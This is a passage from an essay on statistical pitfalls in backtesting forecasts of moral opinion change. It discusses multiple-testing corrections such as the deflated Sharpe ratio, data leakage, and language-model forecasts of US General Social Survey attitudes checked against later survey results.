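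The studies in earlier sections contain small searches of this kind. Strimling and colleagues rescored their registered forecasts without 14 items, and each ProgressGym score in the earlier table is the better of two variants' scores. Most searches are harder to see. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues write in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2014) that people who publish backtests almost never say how many tries they made.

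AI agents quickly increase the number of methods tried. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compose 100 trading strategies and used software that automatically recorded every strategy tested. Without such a record, an agent can run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results.

Attempts by other people matter too. The GSS is public, and social scientists have compared its trends with their theories for decades. If someone tests a theory because it is known to fit those trends, that theory has already been selected from an unknown number of others.

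### The best of many worthless methods

In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues give a formula for how well the best of *N* worthless strategies will seem to do:

*E*_N ≈ (1 − *γ*) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + *γ* Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*Ne*)).

Here *E*_N is the expected best score from *N* independent tries, in standard deviations above a worthless method's average score. *γ* ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant and *e* ≈ 2.718. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 1.645 because 95% of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

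A coin-flipping method averages five correct out of ten, with a standard deviation of 1.58. For 20 tries, *E*_N is 1.90, so the expected best score is 5 + 1.90 × 1.58 = 8.0. The exact expected best score is 7.9.

| Independent tries | *E*_N | Expected best of 10 predictions | Expected best of 100 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 7.5 | 57.9 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 8.0 | 59.5 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 9.0 | 62.7 |

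Adding historical cases reduces the risk of a lucky high score far more than trying fewer methods does. If 20 methods are no better than chance, the best of them is expected to score 80% on ten cases but about 60% on a hundred. Luck alone would be expected to produce a best hit rate of *h* when there are (*E*_N / (2*h* − 1))² independent cases, where *E*_N is the expected maximum of *N* independent standard normal draws and *N* is the number of methods tried. For a hit rate of 60%, that is about 90 cases with 20 methods and 160 with 100.

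Bailey and colleagues make the same calculation for the Sharpe ratio, a strategy's average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. With five years of data, anyone who tries more than 45 independent strategies can expect the best one to show a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1, even if all of them are worthless.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turn this idea into a test of the winning strategy:

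DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(*T* − 1) / √(1 − *g*₃SR + ¼(*g*₄ − 1)SR²) ), with SR₀ = √*V* · *E*_N.

SR is the winning strategy's Sharpe ratio per period, and *T* is the number of periods. *V* is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the tries. It is used to calculate SR₀, the ratio that the best strategy would reach on average if all of them were worthless. The skewness *g*₃ and kurtosis *g*₄ correct for lopsided and extreme returns. Φ is the normal distribution function, and researchers usually require a result of at least 0.95.

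The best strategy in Gencay's search had a yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.69 over five years. After 102 recorded tries, the threshold SR₀ was 1.21. In yearly terms, with the denominator close to 1, this gives (1.69 − 1.21) × √5 ≈ 1.07, and Φ(1.07) = 0.86. The strategy failed the test, and over the next four years, which were not used in the search, its Sharpe ratio was only 0.18, compared with 0.60 for holding all the shares.

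The test does not detect leakage. Gencay also planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, the maximum. The strategy did better in the later years because the leak continued. A moral backtest therefore needs protection against both leakage and repeated tries.

Trying many methods on little data can make the threshold for success unreachable. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) evaluated trading strategies over 139 days after logging 545 tries. The threshold was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, far above that of any strategy in the study. Such a result shows that the test could not have detected a good strategy, not that the strategies were worthless.

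That bar may also have been too high, because the formula treats the tries as independent. Two prompts that differ by one word usually give much the same forecasts. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 similar tries into nine clusters and used nine as *N*. With the same variance, using all 2,304 would have more than doubled the bar. The strategy still fell short of the lower bar, with a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.40.

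### The probability of backtest overfitting

Another measure asks how often the method that wins on one part of the data does poorly on the rest. Bailey and colleagues compute it by dividing the data into an even number of blocks, *S*, and using every possible half of the blocks in turn to pick a winner. They then rank the winner among all *N* methods on the other half. If its rank is *r*, where 1 is the worst, they calculate

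*ω* = *r* / (*N* + 1) and *λ* = ln(*ω* / (1 − *ω*)).

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits in which *λ* is zero or less, meaning the winner did no better than the median method. By convention, a PBO above 5% is a reason to reject the method.

In this invented example, three methods each predict the direction of 20 opinions per decade.

| Correct predictions | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s | Total |
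|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 17 | 16 | 10 | 9 | 52 |
| Method B | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 49 |
| Method C | 8 | 9 | 15 | 14 | 46 |

Four decades can be divided into a selection half and a test half in six ways. When the 1980s and 1990s are used for selection, Method A wins but then comes last on the 2000s and 2010s. When the halves are swapped, Method C wins but then comes last on the earlier decades. In the other four splits, A wins on both halves. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is therefore 2/6, or 33%. The split that selects on the 1980s and 1990s is the most relevant to a forecaster, who has to choose a method using earlier decades and apply it to later ones.

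PBO is easy to misread. If all the methods are equally good, PBO is high because the winner's rank depends on luck. If most are terrible, PBO can be low because a mediocre method can keep its rank. In Gencay's search of 102 tries, PBO was only 1%, although the winner later performed poorly. Bailey and colleagues warn that adding methods that are bound to fail distorts the result, and so does hiding tries. They compare hiding tries to removing patients from a drug trial after the drug has failed to help them.

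### Which assumptions fit moral data

The expected best of *N* tries also works well for moral change prediction, since hit rates and average errors are roughly normal when there are enough independent cases. The deflated Sharpe ratio needs more adaptation because its formula is for a long series of returns, and a survey question asked every two years yields too few data points. PBO can use any score, but splitting 16 opinions into four blocks leaves only four per block.

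A simpler approach is to shuffle the outcomes. The tester keeps every forecast from every try, randomly reassigns the real outcomes to the opinions, and records the best score from any try. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how often the best try would match the reported score by luck. This accounts for similar prompts without requiring a guess at the number of independent tries. But it treats the opinions as interchangeable. If attitudes to divorce and premarital sex moved together, the tester should keep them together when shuffling.

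### How far results fall on new data

Finance has the best evidence on what happens to published results, because new returns arrive every day. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. For each variable, they simulated buying the shares with high predicted returns and betting against those with low predicted returns. The average return was 0.58% a month in the periods the original studies covered. It was 26% lower between the end of those periods and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

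The 26% is an upper limit on the effect of searching for variables that happened to fit, because some investors probably learned of the findings before publication and traded on them. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall after publication to investors who read the research. Publishing a theory of moral change is much less likely to cancel the change, so 26% is the more relevant figure for moral prediction.

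Performance fell much more for individual trading algorithms. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki et al., 2016) compared backtests with later performance for 888 algorithms from Quantopian, a website where amateurs and professionals built trading strategies. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later Sharpe ratios. The more backtests an algorithm's creator had run, the larger the gap between backtest and later performance. One likely reason for the contrast is that McLean and Pontiff had more data, averaging 27 years per variable.

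*Is There a Replication Crisis in Finance?* (Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen, 2023) disputes the more pessimistic view of published research. It finds that most published predictors can be replicated and also work in new data from 93 countries. In its statistical model, the large number of predictors strengthens the evidence instead of weakening it. These findings are compatible with a 26% fall in returns, since most of the original return remains. They also show why it matters to report every attempt, because agreement among many related results is evidence but the best result picked from many may not be.

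A good theory of why a method works is no substitute for testing it on new data, because the method may still be overfitted. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, compared about 200 published predictors with the results of a blind search through 29,000 accounting ratios. The search kept ratios that had done well in the same periods as the published predictors. Afterwards, the published predictors earned 53% of their original returns and the ratios from the search earned 51%. The blind search had therefore found real patterns, so trying many methods is not futile. But predictors that researchers had explained as a reward for risk did no better. A moral philosopher's explanation of why a method works deserves similar caution if the philosopher already knew the history.

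### Moral changes are not independent cases

The coin-flipping calculations assume that each case is separate. If *n* scores have the same variance and each pair has a correlation of *ρ*, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent scores. With 16 opinion series, as in Ghenis's test, and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 16/8.5 ≈ 1.9. Adding more series hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2 in this case. With a correlation of 0.1, the 16 series would be worth 6.4 independent ones. The 97 portfolios in McLean and Pontiff's study had an average correlation of only 0.033, which makes them worth about 23.

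The relevant correlation is between the method's errors, not between the opinions themselves. If ten opinions all become more liberal, a method that predicts each one with a separate coin flip has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right. A method that uses one flip for all ten has a 50% chance. Theories of moral change often resemble the second method, because they predict that most opinions will move the same way. Scoring a method by its margin over the one-direction baseline removes some of this shared movement and leaves more independent evidence.

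Moral changes in different countries can also share causes. Britain, Germany, Austria, Poland and Canada all extended the national vote to women in 1918. A method that predicts all five changes may have been right about the First World War and its consequences rather than about each country separately.

Several as-of dates do not necessarily provide several independent tests. Strimling and colleagues' backtest used four starting years, but all its forecasts were for 2018, so anything unusual that happened to opinion between 2016 and 2018 affected the measured accuracy of them all.

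### Gaps between training and test periods

Many methods learn from earlier changes before they predict later ones, and the two periods can overlap unnoticed. Suppose a method predicts how far an opinion will move in 20 years, and the test starts in 2000. A training case that starts in 1990 has its outcome in 2010, so the method would learn from part of the period it is supposed to predict. The tester has to drop every training case whose outcome falls after 2000, a step finance researchers call purging.

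For slow changes, this uses up most of the record. With GSS results up to 2024, a 20-year forecast can start in any of the 33 years from 1972 to 2004, if the survey is treated as annual for simplicity.

| Starting years | Use | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1972–1980 | Training, with outcomes by 2000 | 9 |
| 1981–1999 | None | 19 |
| 2000–2004 | Testing | 5 |

With a two-year forecast, the tester would lose only one starting year, 1999. The problem is therefore worst for the long forecasts that matter most in moral prediction.

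Even after purging, the last training outcomes and the first test cases come from the same surveys, so an unusual sample in 2000 would affect both. Leaving an extra gap, or embargo, reduces this overlap. A gap of five years would cut the training years from nine to four. Since the remaining years are next to each other and cover the same opinions, they provide less evidence than four independent cases would.

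Testing language models involves a similar trade-off. Li and colleagues, who developed FinCAD, point out that a model can't have memorised outcomes from after its training cutoff, but that this period is too short for statistically reliable conclusions.

Training and test topics also need to be far enough apart. If a method trains on opinions about same-sex relations, same-sex marriage is hardly a new topic to test it on. Keeping all questions about sexuality on one side of the split avoids this problem but leaves fewer separate groups.

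### Logging, fixing and holding back

The easiest remedy is to log every try, including the failed and abandoned ones, with its prompt, model version, data and score. A log that depends on the tester's memory will be incomplete. In Gencay's system, every strategy has to go through one program to get a score, and that program keeps the log. A moral backtest could work the same way if a colleague or a server held the outcomes and counted each request for a score.

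If researchers fix the analysis before scoring, they make only one try, so they can use the ordinary single-test threshold for judging whether a result is luck. Gencay did this with his own trading system. It earned 34% on gold from 2007 to 2016 but lost 13% from 2017 to 2025, while gold gained 257%.

When the cases are historical, even an analysis fixed in advance follows some unrecorded search. Someone who writes down a theory of moral change in 2026 has already discarded the ideas that obviously don't fit abolition or women's suffrage, and these don't appear in the log. Only forecasts registered before the outcome avoid this completely.

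Holding back some cases until the end gives partial protection. Bailey and colleagues are sceptical of it in finance because researchers usually know how markets behaved in the held-back period and may already have used the data. They also cite advice against holding back data when there are fewer than 1,000 observations. Both objections apply to moral history, so the choice of cases matters. Britain would be a poor choice because testers already know its history. Uruguay, which in 1913 let women divorce without giving a reason, would be better for testers who have never studied it. Choosing an unfamiliar country does not help if the forecaster is a language model trained on text about that country.

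Alternatively, a colleague could hold back a group of survey questions that nobody on the team has looked at. Suppose there are 20 of them and their outcomes are independent. For a single fixed method, the pass mark must be 15 correct directions to keep the chance of passing by luck below 5%. A method that is right 70% of the time would reach that mark only about 42% of the time, so the test would reject it more often than not. If the team then adjusts the method and tests it again on the same questions, that counts as another try.

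## Backtests compared with forecasts made before the outcome

Holding back survey questions only partly protects a backtest from leakage if the team already knows roughly how opinion moved, or uses a language model trained on text that shows it. In a forward test, the forecasters record their predictions before anyone can know the outcome. Few methods for predicting moral opinion have been through both a backtest and a forward test. Ghenis's 2026 preprint on language models and the General Social Survey comes close, because it combines a 14-year backtest with a test on survey results that the model could not have had access to.

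### The 14-year backtest

For the backtest, Ghenis gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct the survey history of each opinion up to 2010 and asked it to predict the percentage in 2024. The average error across 16 opinions was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for a baseline that assumed no change.

The model predicted the direction of change correctly for 14 of the 16 opinions. Ghenis reports 15, but his own results show two errors. The model predicted that opposition to the death penalty would fall from 32% to 30%, but opposition rose to 40%. It also predicted a rise in the share of people calling themselves liberal, which stayed at 29%. Always predicting a rise would have been correct for 13 opinions, the number that moved towards the answer Ghenis codes as liberal. Adding seven points to every figure for 2010 would also have given an average error of 6.4. Nobody in 2010 knew that seven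 was a good number to add, but the calculation shows that a forecast could get the model's score with little information about individual opinions.

The model's training cutoff was September 2021, so its training text could cover more than 11 of the 14 years the model was supposed to predict, including the GSS results up to 2018. Ghenis acknowledges that this may have contaminated the test. His figures allow a rough check for five of the opinions.

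| Opinion | 2010 | 2018 | 2024 | Model's forecast for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premarital sex is not wrong at all | 53% | 62% | 65% | 56% |
| The government spends too little on racial issues | 34% | 56% | 51% | 37% |
| Abortion should be legal for any reason | 44% | 50% | 60% | 46% |
| Gun buyers should need a permit | 74% | 72% | 70% | 72% |
| Opposes the death penalty | 32% | 37% | 40% | 30% |

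If the model had repeated memorised 2018 figures, its average error on these five opinions would have been 4.6 points. Its actual average error was 9.8 points, and most of its forecasts stayed close to the 2010 figures, so it probably made little use of memorised survey results. It may still have had general information about which way opinion was moving, for example from the legalisation of marijuana in many states after 2010.

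### The forecast for 2024

The cleaner test used GPT-4o, whose training cutoff was October 2023, before the survey interviews took place between April and December 2024. Ghenis told the model that it was a social scientist in 2021 and gave it six past figures for the share of Americans who call same-sex relations "not wrong at all", ending with 62% in 2021. The model predicted 69% for 2024, with a 90% interval from 66% to 72%, but the survey found 54.7%.

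The model was off by 14.3 points. A prediction of no change from 62% would have been off by 7.3 points, about half as much. The prompt also left out the 2022 survey result of 61%, which was published five months before the model's cutoff and might have suggested that the rise was over.

The only other opinion in this test was support for legalising marijuana, which the model predicted would be 73%, with an interval from 70% to 76%. The survey found 68.5%. If the intervals had been accurate and the errors independent, both results would have fallen outside them in only one of a hundred such tests, which is reasonable evidence that the model was overconfident. Two opinions are far too few to show whether it forecasts better or worse than a simple rule, especially since both errors came from expecting a liberal trend to continue and so count as fewer than two independent tests.

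Ghenis's book chapter *Simulating Values* describes a wider test, in which GPT-4o predicted 17 opinions for 2024 from data up to 2021. Its average error was 4.8 points, compared with 7.2 for linear extrapolation and 10.6 for the historical mean. The chapter reports a 2.2-fold improvement over extrapolation, but these errors give a 1.5-fold improvement over extrapolation and a 2.2-fold improvement over the historical mean.

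The chapter gives no result for the naive baseline, a forecast of no change. For the six opinions with figures for both 2021 and 2024 in the preprint, that forecast would have missed by only 3.3 points on average. The other 11 may have moved more, so this does not prove that the model did worse than the baseline. But the historical mean is a very weak benchmark for an opinion that has risen for decades, because it includes the low figures from the 1970s. The chapter's data also need checking, because the chapter puts acceptance of same-sex relations in 2022 at 72%, while the preprint puts it at 61%.

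Neither test of GPT-4o was strictly a forward test. The 2024 results could not have been in the model's training data, but they were already public when Ghenis wrote up the comparison. A researcher who can see the results can still choose which opinions, prompts and baselines to report.

### Backlash, survey method or noise

One possible explanation for the fall in acceptance is the GSS's switch from face-to-face interviews to web forms. If some respondents had always disapproved of same-sex relations but did not want to tell an interviewer, the switch would lower measured acceptance without any change in opinion. What a tester sees is

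observed change = real change + effect of the new method.

The organisers could separate the two by randomly assigning people to an interview or a web form in the same year. If 58% of those interviewed and 55% of those online chose "not wrong at all", using the web form instead of an interview would lower the share by 3 percentage points.

The timing counts against this explanation. By Ghenis's own account, the GSS used mainly web questionnaires in both 2022 and 2024, and acceptance fell from 61% to 55% between those surveys. Gallup, which asks a similar question by telephone, also found a fall, from 71% in 2022 to 64% in 2023.

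Sampling error is also unlikely to explain the whole seven-point fall between 2021 and 2024. If 1,500 people answered the GSS question in each survey, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points in a simple random sample, or 2.5 points if the survey's more complex design doubled the variance. The fall is 2.8 times the larger figure.

Ghenis leans towards backlash as the explanation, the idea that social progress provokes organised opposition. Acceptance fell by seven points among Republicans, five among Democrats and two among independents, which only weakly supports this because differences of two points between such groups could easily be chance. It also fell by ten points among people aged 18 to 29, which is hard to reconcile with theories that opinion becomes more liberal mainly because younger generations replace older ones. Part of the fall is probably real, but its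 cause is unclear.

Gallup's earlier result prompted a small forward test. In *Backlash of Homophobia?* (2023), the data scientist Allen Downey argued that the drop to 64% was mostly random variation and a return from a record high. He expected generational replacement and a widening moral circle to continue the long-term rise. He wrote that he would bet on the next figure being at least three points higher. Gallup's 2024 figure was again 64%. Readers can tell that his forecast was wrong because it had a date and a threshold, though one miss does not refute his view of the long-term trend.

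### Reinterpreting a miss

Ghenis calls the 2024 result a critical failure in his introduction and a cautionary result in his conclusion. In between, he argues that the long rise in acceptance is robust and that the recent fall is noise. He writes that AI systems should be guided by what people would value after long reflection and without material scarcity, not by what they think in a particular year.

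This may be the right question for that purpose, but no survey can answer it. The 2024 test measured whether a model could predict a particular figure, and the model failed. If the forecast is reinterpreted as being about a society without scarcity, neither that failure nor any later survey result can count against it. If the survey had found 69%, Ghenis would hardly have dismissed the correct forecast as a match with short-term noise.

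He is open about this. He begins his list of nine limitations by saying that he did not register the study in advance, that its framing changed during the analysis, and that he explained the reversal only after finding it. He adds that he tested only opinions with some history of change, which may make the models look better than they are, and that the cleanest test covers one to three years, so claims about decades are speculation. Intervals that should have contained 90% of results contained only about 40% to 50%, for both the simple methods and the language models. The remaining limitations are the new survey method, the restriction to the United States, possible contamination of the backtest, the uncertain link between income and liberal values, and the lack of any rule for turning forecasts into goals for AI systems.

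The preprint also contains forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, which Ghenis asks readers to treat as registered predictions. For 2030, it predicts that 66% will call same-sex relations "not wrong at all", with an 80% interval from 57% to 75%. *Simulating Values* predicts 62%, with an interval from 49% to 75%. A survey result of 55% in 2030 would fall outside the preprint's interval but inside the other version's. A registered forecast needs a single dated version for its score to be meaningful.

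Before adjustment, the 80% intervals were too narrow and contained only 59% of the 2024 results. Ghenis widened them by 21%, a factor he chose using those same results. If the errors are roughly normal, this raises the coverage to only about 68%. One interval, for support for legal marijuana in 2050, runs from 57% to an impossible 103%.

### Filling gaps in a survey

Some studies that seem to test forecasting measure how well a model fills in missing survey answers. Kim and Lee estimate answers for years when the GSS did not ask a question. To check their estimates, they hide about 10% of the combinations of question and year, train a model on the rest, and compare its estimates with the hidden answers.

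They report results separately for three kinds of gap. The measure is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen "agree" answer above a randomly chosen "disagree" answer, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Position of the hidden year | Score |
|---|---|
| Before all the years the model has seen for that question | 0.842 |
| Between years it has seen | 0.868 |
| After all the years it has seen | 0.852 |

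Kim and Lee call the last case forecasting, but the model has information that no forecaster would have. Suppose it is trained on answers to a question up to 1990 and has to estimate the answers for 2010. Its training data also include the same respondents' 2010 answers on other subjects. Someone's views on premarital sex and abortion in 2010 are good predictors of their view of same-sex marriage that year, but a forecaster in 1990 could not have had those answers.

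The measure is also poorly suited to detecting change over time. A model can score well by telling apart people with different views, even if its estimate of how far the whole country has moved is wrong. When Kim and Lee randomly shuffled the model's information about survey years, the score fell only from 0.857 to 0.849. Shuffling what the model had learned about individual respondents lowered the score to 0.720.

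These are not flaws for a study that mainly aims to reconstruct opinion. Because the GSS often adds or drops whole groups of related questions, Kim and Lee repeat the test with entire groups hidden, so that the model cannot rely on a nearly identical question from the same year. They also compare estimates for missing years with polls by other organisations. A high score on this task shows that a model can estimate past opinion from other evidence of the same period, but not that it could have predicted that opinion beforehand.

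### Social scientists' forecasts during the pandemic

Experts have had trouble beating simple rules when they forecast before the outcome is known. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a study that invited teams of researchers to predict 12 monthly measures of American society, covering life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for the two main parties, political polarisation, and racial and gender bias. All the teams received the same historical data, starting in January 2017, and could use any method.

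| | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Months predicted | May 2020 to April 2021 | November 2020 to April 2021 |
| Teams | 86 | 120 |
| Forecasts | 359 | 546 |
| Measures on which scientists clearly beat all three simple methods | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The simple methods were the historical average, a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds random steps, and a straight line through past data. To compare measures with different units, the organisers used the mean absolute scaled error:

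MASE = (average error of the forecasts) / (average change from one month to the next in the historical data).

If support for a party usually moved by two points a month and the forecasts missed by six, the MASE is 3. In the first tournament, the scientists' average MASE was above 1 for nine of the 12 measures. That alone doesn't show that they forecast badly, because the historical data came from calmer years and forecasting a year ahead is harder than forecasting a month ahead. It is more informative to compare the scientists with simple methods over the same months, and with 802 members of the public, who were about as accurate as the scientists overall, though the scientists did better on four measures.

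The results for moral attitudes are slightly more encouraging. In the second tournament, scientists beat the simple methods on five measures, all of racial or gender bias. However, the bias data came from volunteers on a website, so the scientists were partly predicting who would visit it. On political polarisation, their errors were about twice those of a straight-line forecast.

Teams that used the historical data were more accurate than those that relied on theory or intuition alone, and simpler statistical models did better than complex ones. Teams with published research on the subject had a small advantage. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Only one of the top forecasters in the first tournament repeated that success in the second, although accuracy in the two tournaments was modestly related overall.

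The pandemic made this year unusually hard to forecast, but it also shows the difficulty a backtest would have missed. The Forecasting Collaborative points out that people who predict past share prices already know which wars, bubbles and crises occurred, so doing so tests their explanations more than their foresight. Forecasters in May 2020 had no such knowledge of the months ahead. Their average MASE was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the next six, so the nearer months were harder to predict. Many measures had moved sharply at the start of the pandemic and then begun to return to normal. Anyone choosing a method for a backtest in 2026 would know this and could favour one that predicts such a return.

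The tournaments did not backtest the same teams, so their results cannot show how much hindsight would have improved the scores. For moral opinion, the closest comparison is still the registered test of moral argument theory, in which the method beat a forecast of no change by much less than it had in its backtest.

### Predictions for countries nobody had surveyed

In *Exploring the Unknown* (2005), the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel published predictions for 122 societies before the next round of the World Values Survey. Almost half had never taken part in the survey. According to their theory, economic security leads people to care less about survival and more about self-expression, while a country's religious and political history continues to influence its values.

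They placed each country on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. They also predicted answers to two survey questions, one of them on whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. For a country with no earlier survey and no communist past, the predicted percentage who agree is

41.23 − 0.557*G* − 32.2*Z*,

where *G* is national income per person in thousands of dollars and *Z* is a number for the country's cultural region. Kenya had an income of about $1,000 and sub-Saharan Africa has a *Z* of −0.41, so the prediction is 41.23 − 0.56 + 13.20 ≈ 54%.

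To show that their method worked, Inglehart and Welzel first "predicted" the positions of 64 societies in the 1999–2001 surveys. Most countries score between −2 and 2 on each of the two scales, and the average errors were 0.36 and 0.37. For 12 societies that were new to the survey, the average error was 0.34, compared with 0.99 if each had been placed at the overall mean.

This backtest has a leak. The regional numbers came from earlier surveys, but the other weights in the equations appear to have been fitted to the 1999–2001 results that the model was supposed to predict. The equations use all 64 societies, including the 12 that had no earlier results. The effect is probably modest because there are so few weights and so many countries, but these were not the out-of-sample predictions that Inglehart and Welzel describe.

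They also left out the naive baseline, which is very strong here. In *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010), they report that countries' positions in successive surveys correlate at 0.95 for self-expression and 0.92 for secular values. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, do not shift on average and change by normally distributed amounts, the average change between surveys is

√(2/π) · √(2(1 − *r*)),

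where *r* is the correlation. This gives 0.25 for self-expression and 0.32 for secular values. Both figures are below the errors of the model, so for countries with an earlier survey, assuming no change would probably have been more accurate. The model is more useful for countries without one, where nobody has a previous value to repeat.

For countries already surveyed, the published predictions for 2005 are close to the naive baseline. Sweden's predicted score for secular values, for example, rises only from 1.60 to 1.69. A high correlation between these predictions and the later results would mainly show that differences between countries such as Sweden and Zimbabwe had persisted.

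Inglehart and Welzel promised to test their predictions when the data arrived, but no one appears to have published a score. Their 2010 article maps 53 societies from the new surveys, fewer than half of those they had made predictions for, and uses the results for a different argument. Anyone can still score the predictions, since they and the survey data are public. A fair test would report the countries new to the survey separately and compare the rest with their previous positions.

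Inglehart had also made a much longer forecast in 1971. Using surveys from six West European countries, he suggested that younger generations were forming different values from their parents and that this was transforming political culture. In *Changing Values among Western Publics from 1970 to 2006*, he concluded that the predicted changes had occurred. Knowledge of the outcome cannot explain this success, and the 35-year horizon is far longer than in any other forward test described here. But in 1971 he wrote only that a transformation "may be taking place", gave no amount or deadline, and later judged the result himself. A stricter forecast could have specified how many people in each country would hold the new values by 2006.

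### Slow answers and moving targets

Forecasters in a forward test cannot know the outcome, but the test needs many results to distinguish a good method from a lucky one. If a method's forecasts are more accurate than the naive baseline for 60% of opinions, a tester needs about 150 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting this advantage at the usual 5% significance level. With 16 opinions and a survey every two years, that takes almost 20 years. With 60 opinions, as in the registered test of moral argument theory, it takes three surveys, or more if the opinions are related.

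A method may be out of date by the time its forecasts can be scored. Testers who score GPT-4o's forecasts for 2050, for example, will learn little about the methods forecasters use then. Testers can record forecasts from each new model on the same questions, which at least shows whether newer models improve. They still have to wait for changes that take decades, and success over two years is weak evidence of success over 50.

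The survey can also change before the outcome is measured. Organisers reword or drop questions, or change how they collect responses, as the GSS did. A registered forecast should therefore specify the exact question, the population and what happens if the collection method changes. Without such rules, the forecaster can decide after a wrong forecast that the survey no longer measures the same thing.

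A researcher who recorded many forecasts privately and published only the best would bring back the problem of repeated tries. Public registration prevents this only if the researcher reports on every registered forecast. Few researchers seem to have registered forecasts of moral opinion in 2025 or 2026, so even failed forecasts would be useful.

A published forecast may also affect what it predicts. Let *y*₀ be the result without the forecast, *f* the forecast and *κ* the strength of its influence. The result becomes

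*y* = *y*₀ + *κ*(*f* − *y*₀),

and the forecaster's error shrinks from |*f* − *y*₀| to (1 − *κ*)|*f* − *y*₀| when *κ* is between 0 and 1. If 55% of people would have held an opinion, the forecast was 69% and *κ* is 0.1, the survey finds 56.4% and the error falls from 14 points to 12.6. If the forecast instead alarms opponents and they campaign harder, *κ* is negative and the error grows.

For a preprint that few people read, *κ* is close to zero. It could be larger if developers followed the proposal in *Simulating Values* and trained AI systems towards the values people are forecast to hold. Users would then hear those values from the systems every day, which could help make the forecast come true. Testers can avoid this by keeping the forecasts sealed until the survey is over. Until then, they can publish only a digital fingerprint of the forecasts, which lets others check later that nobody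 altered them.
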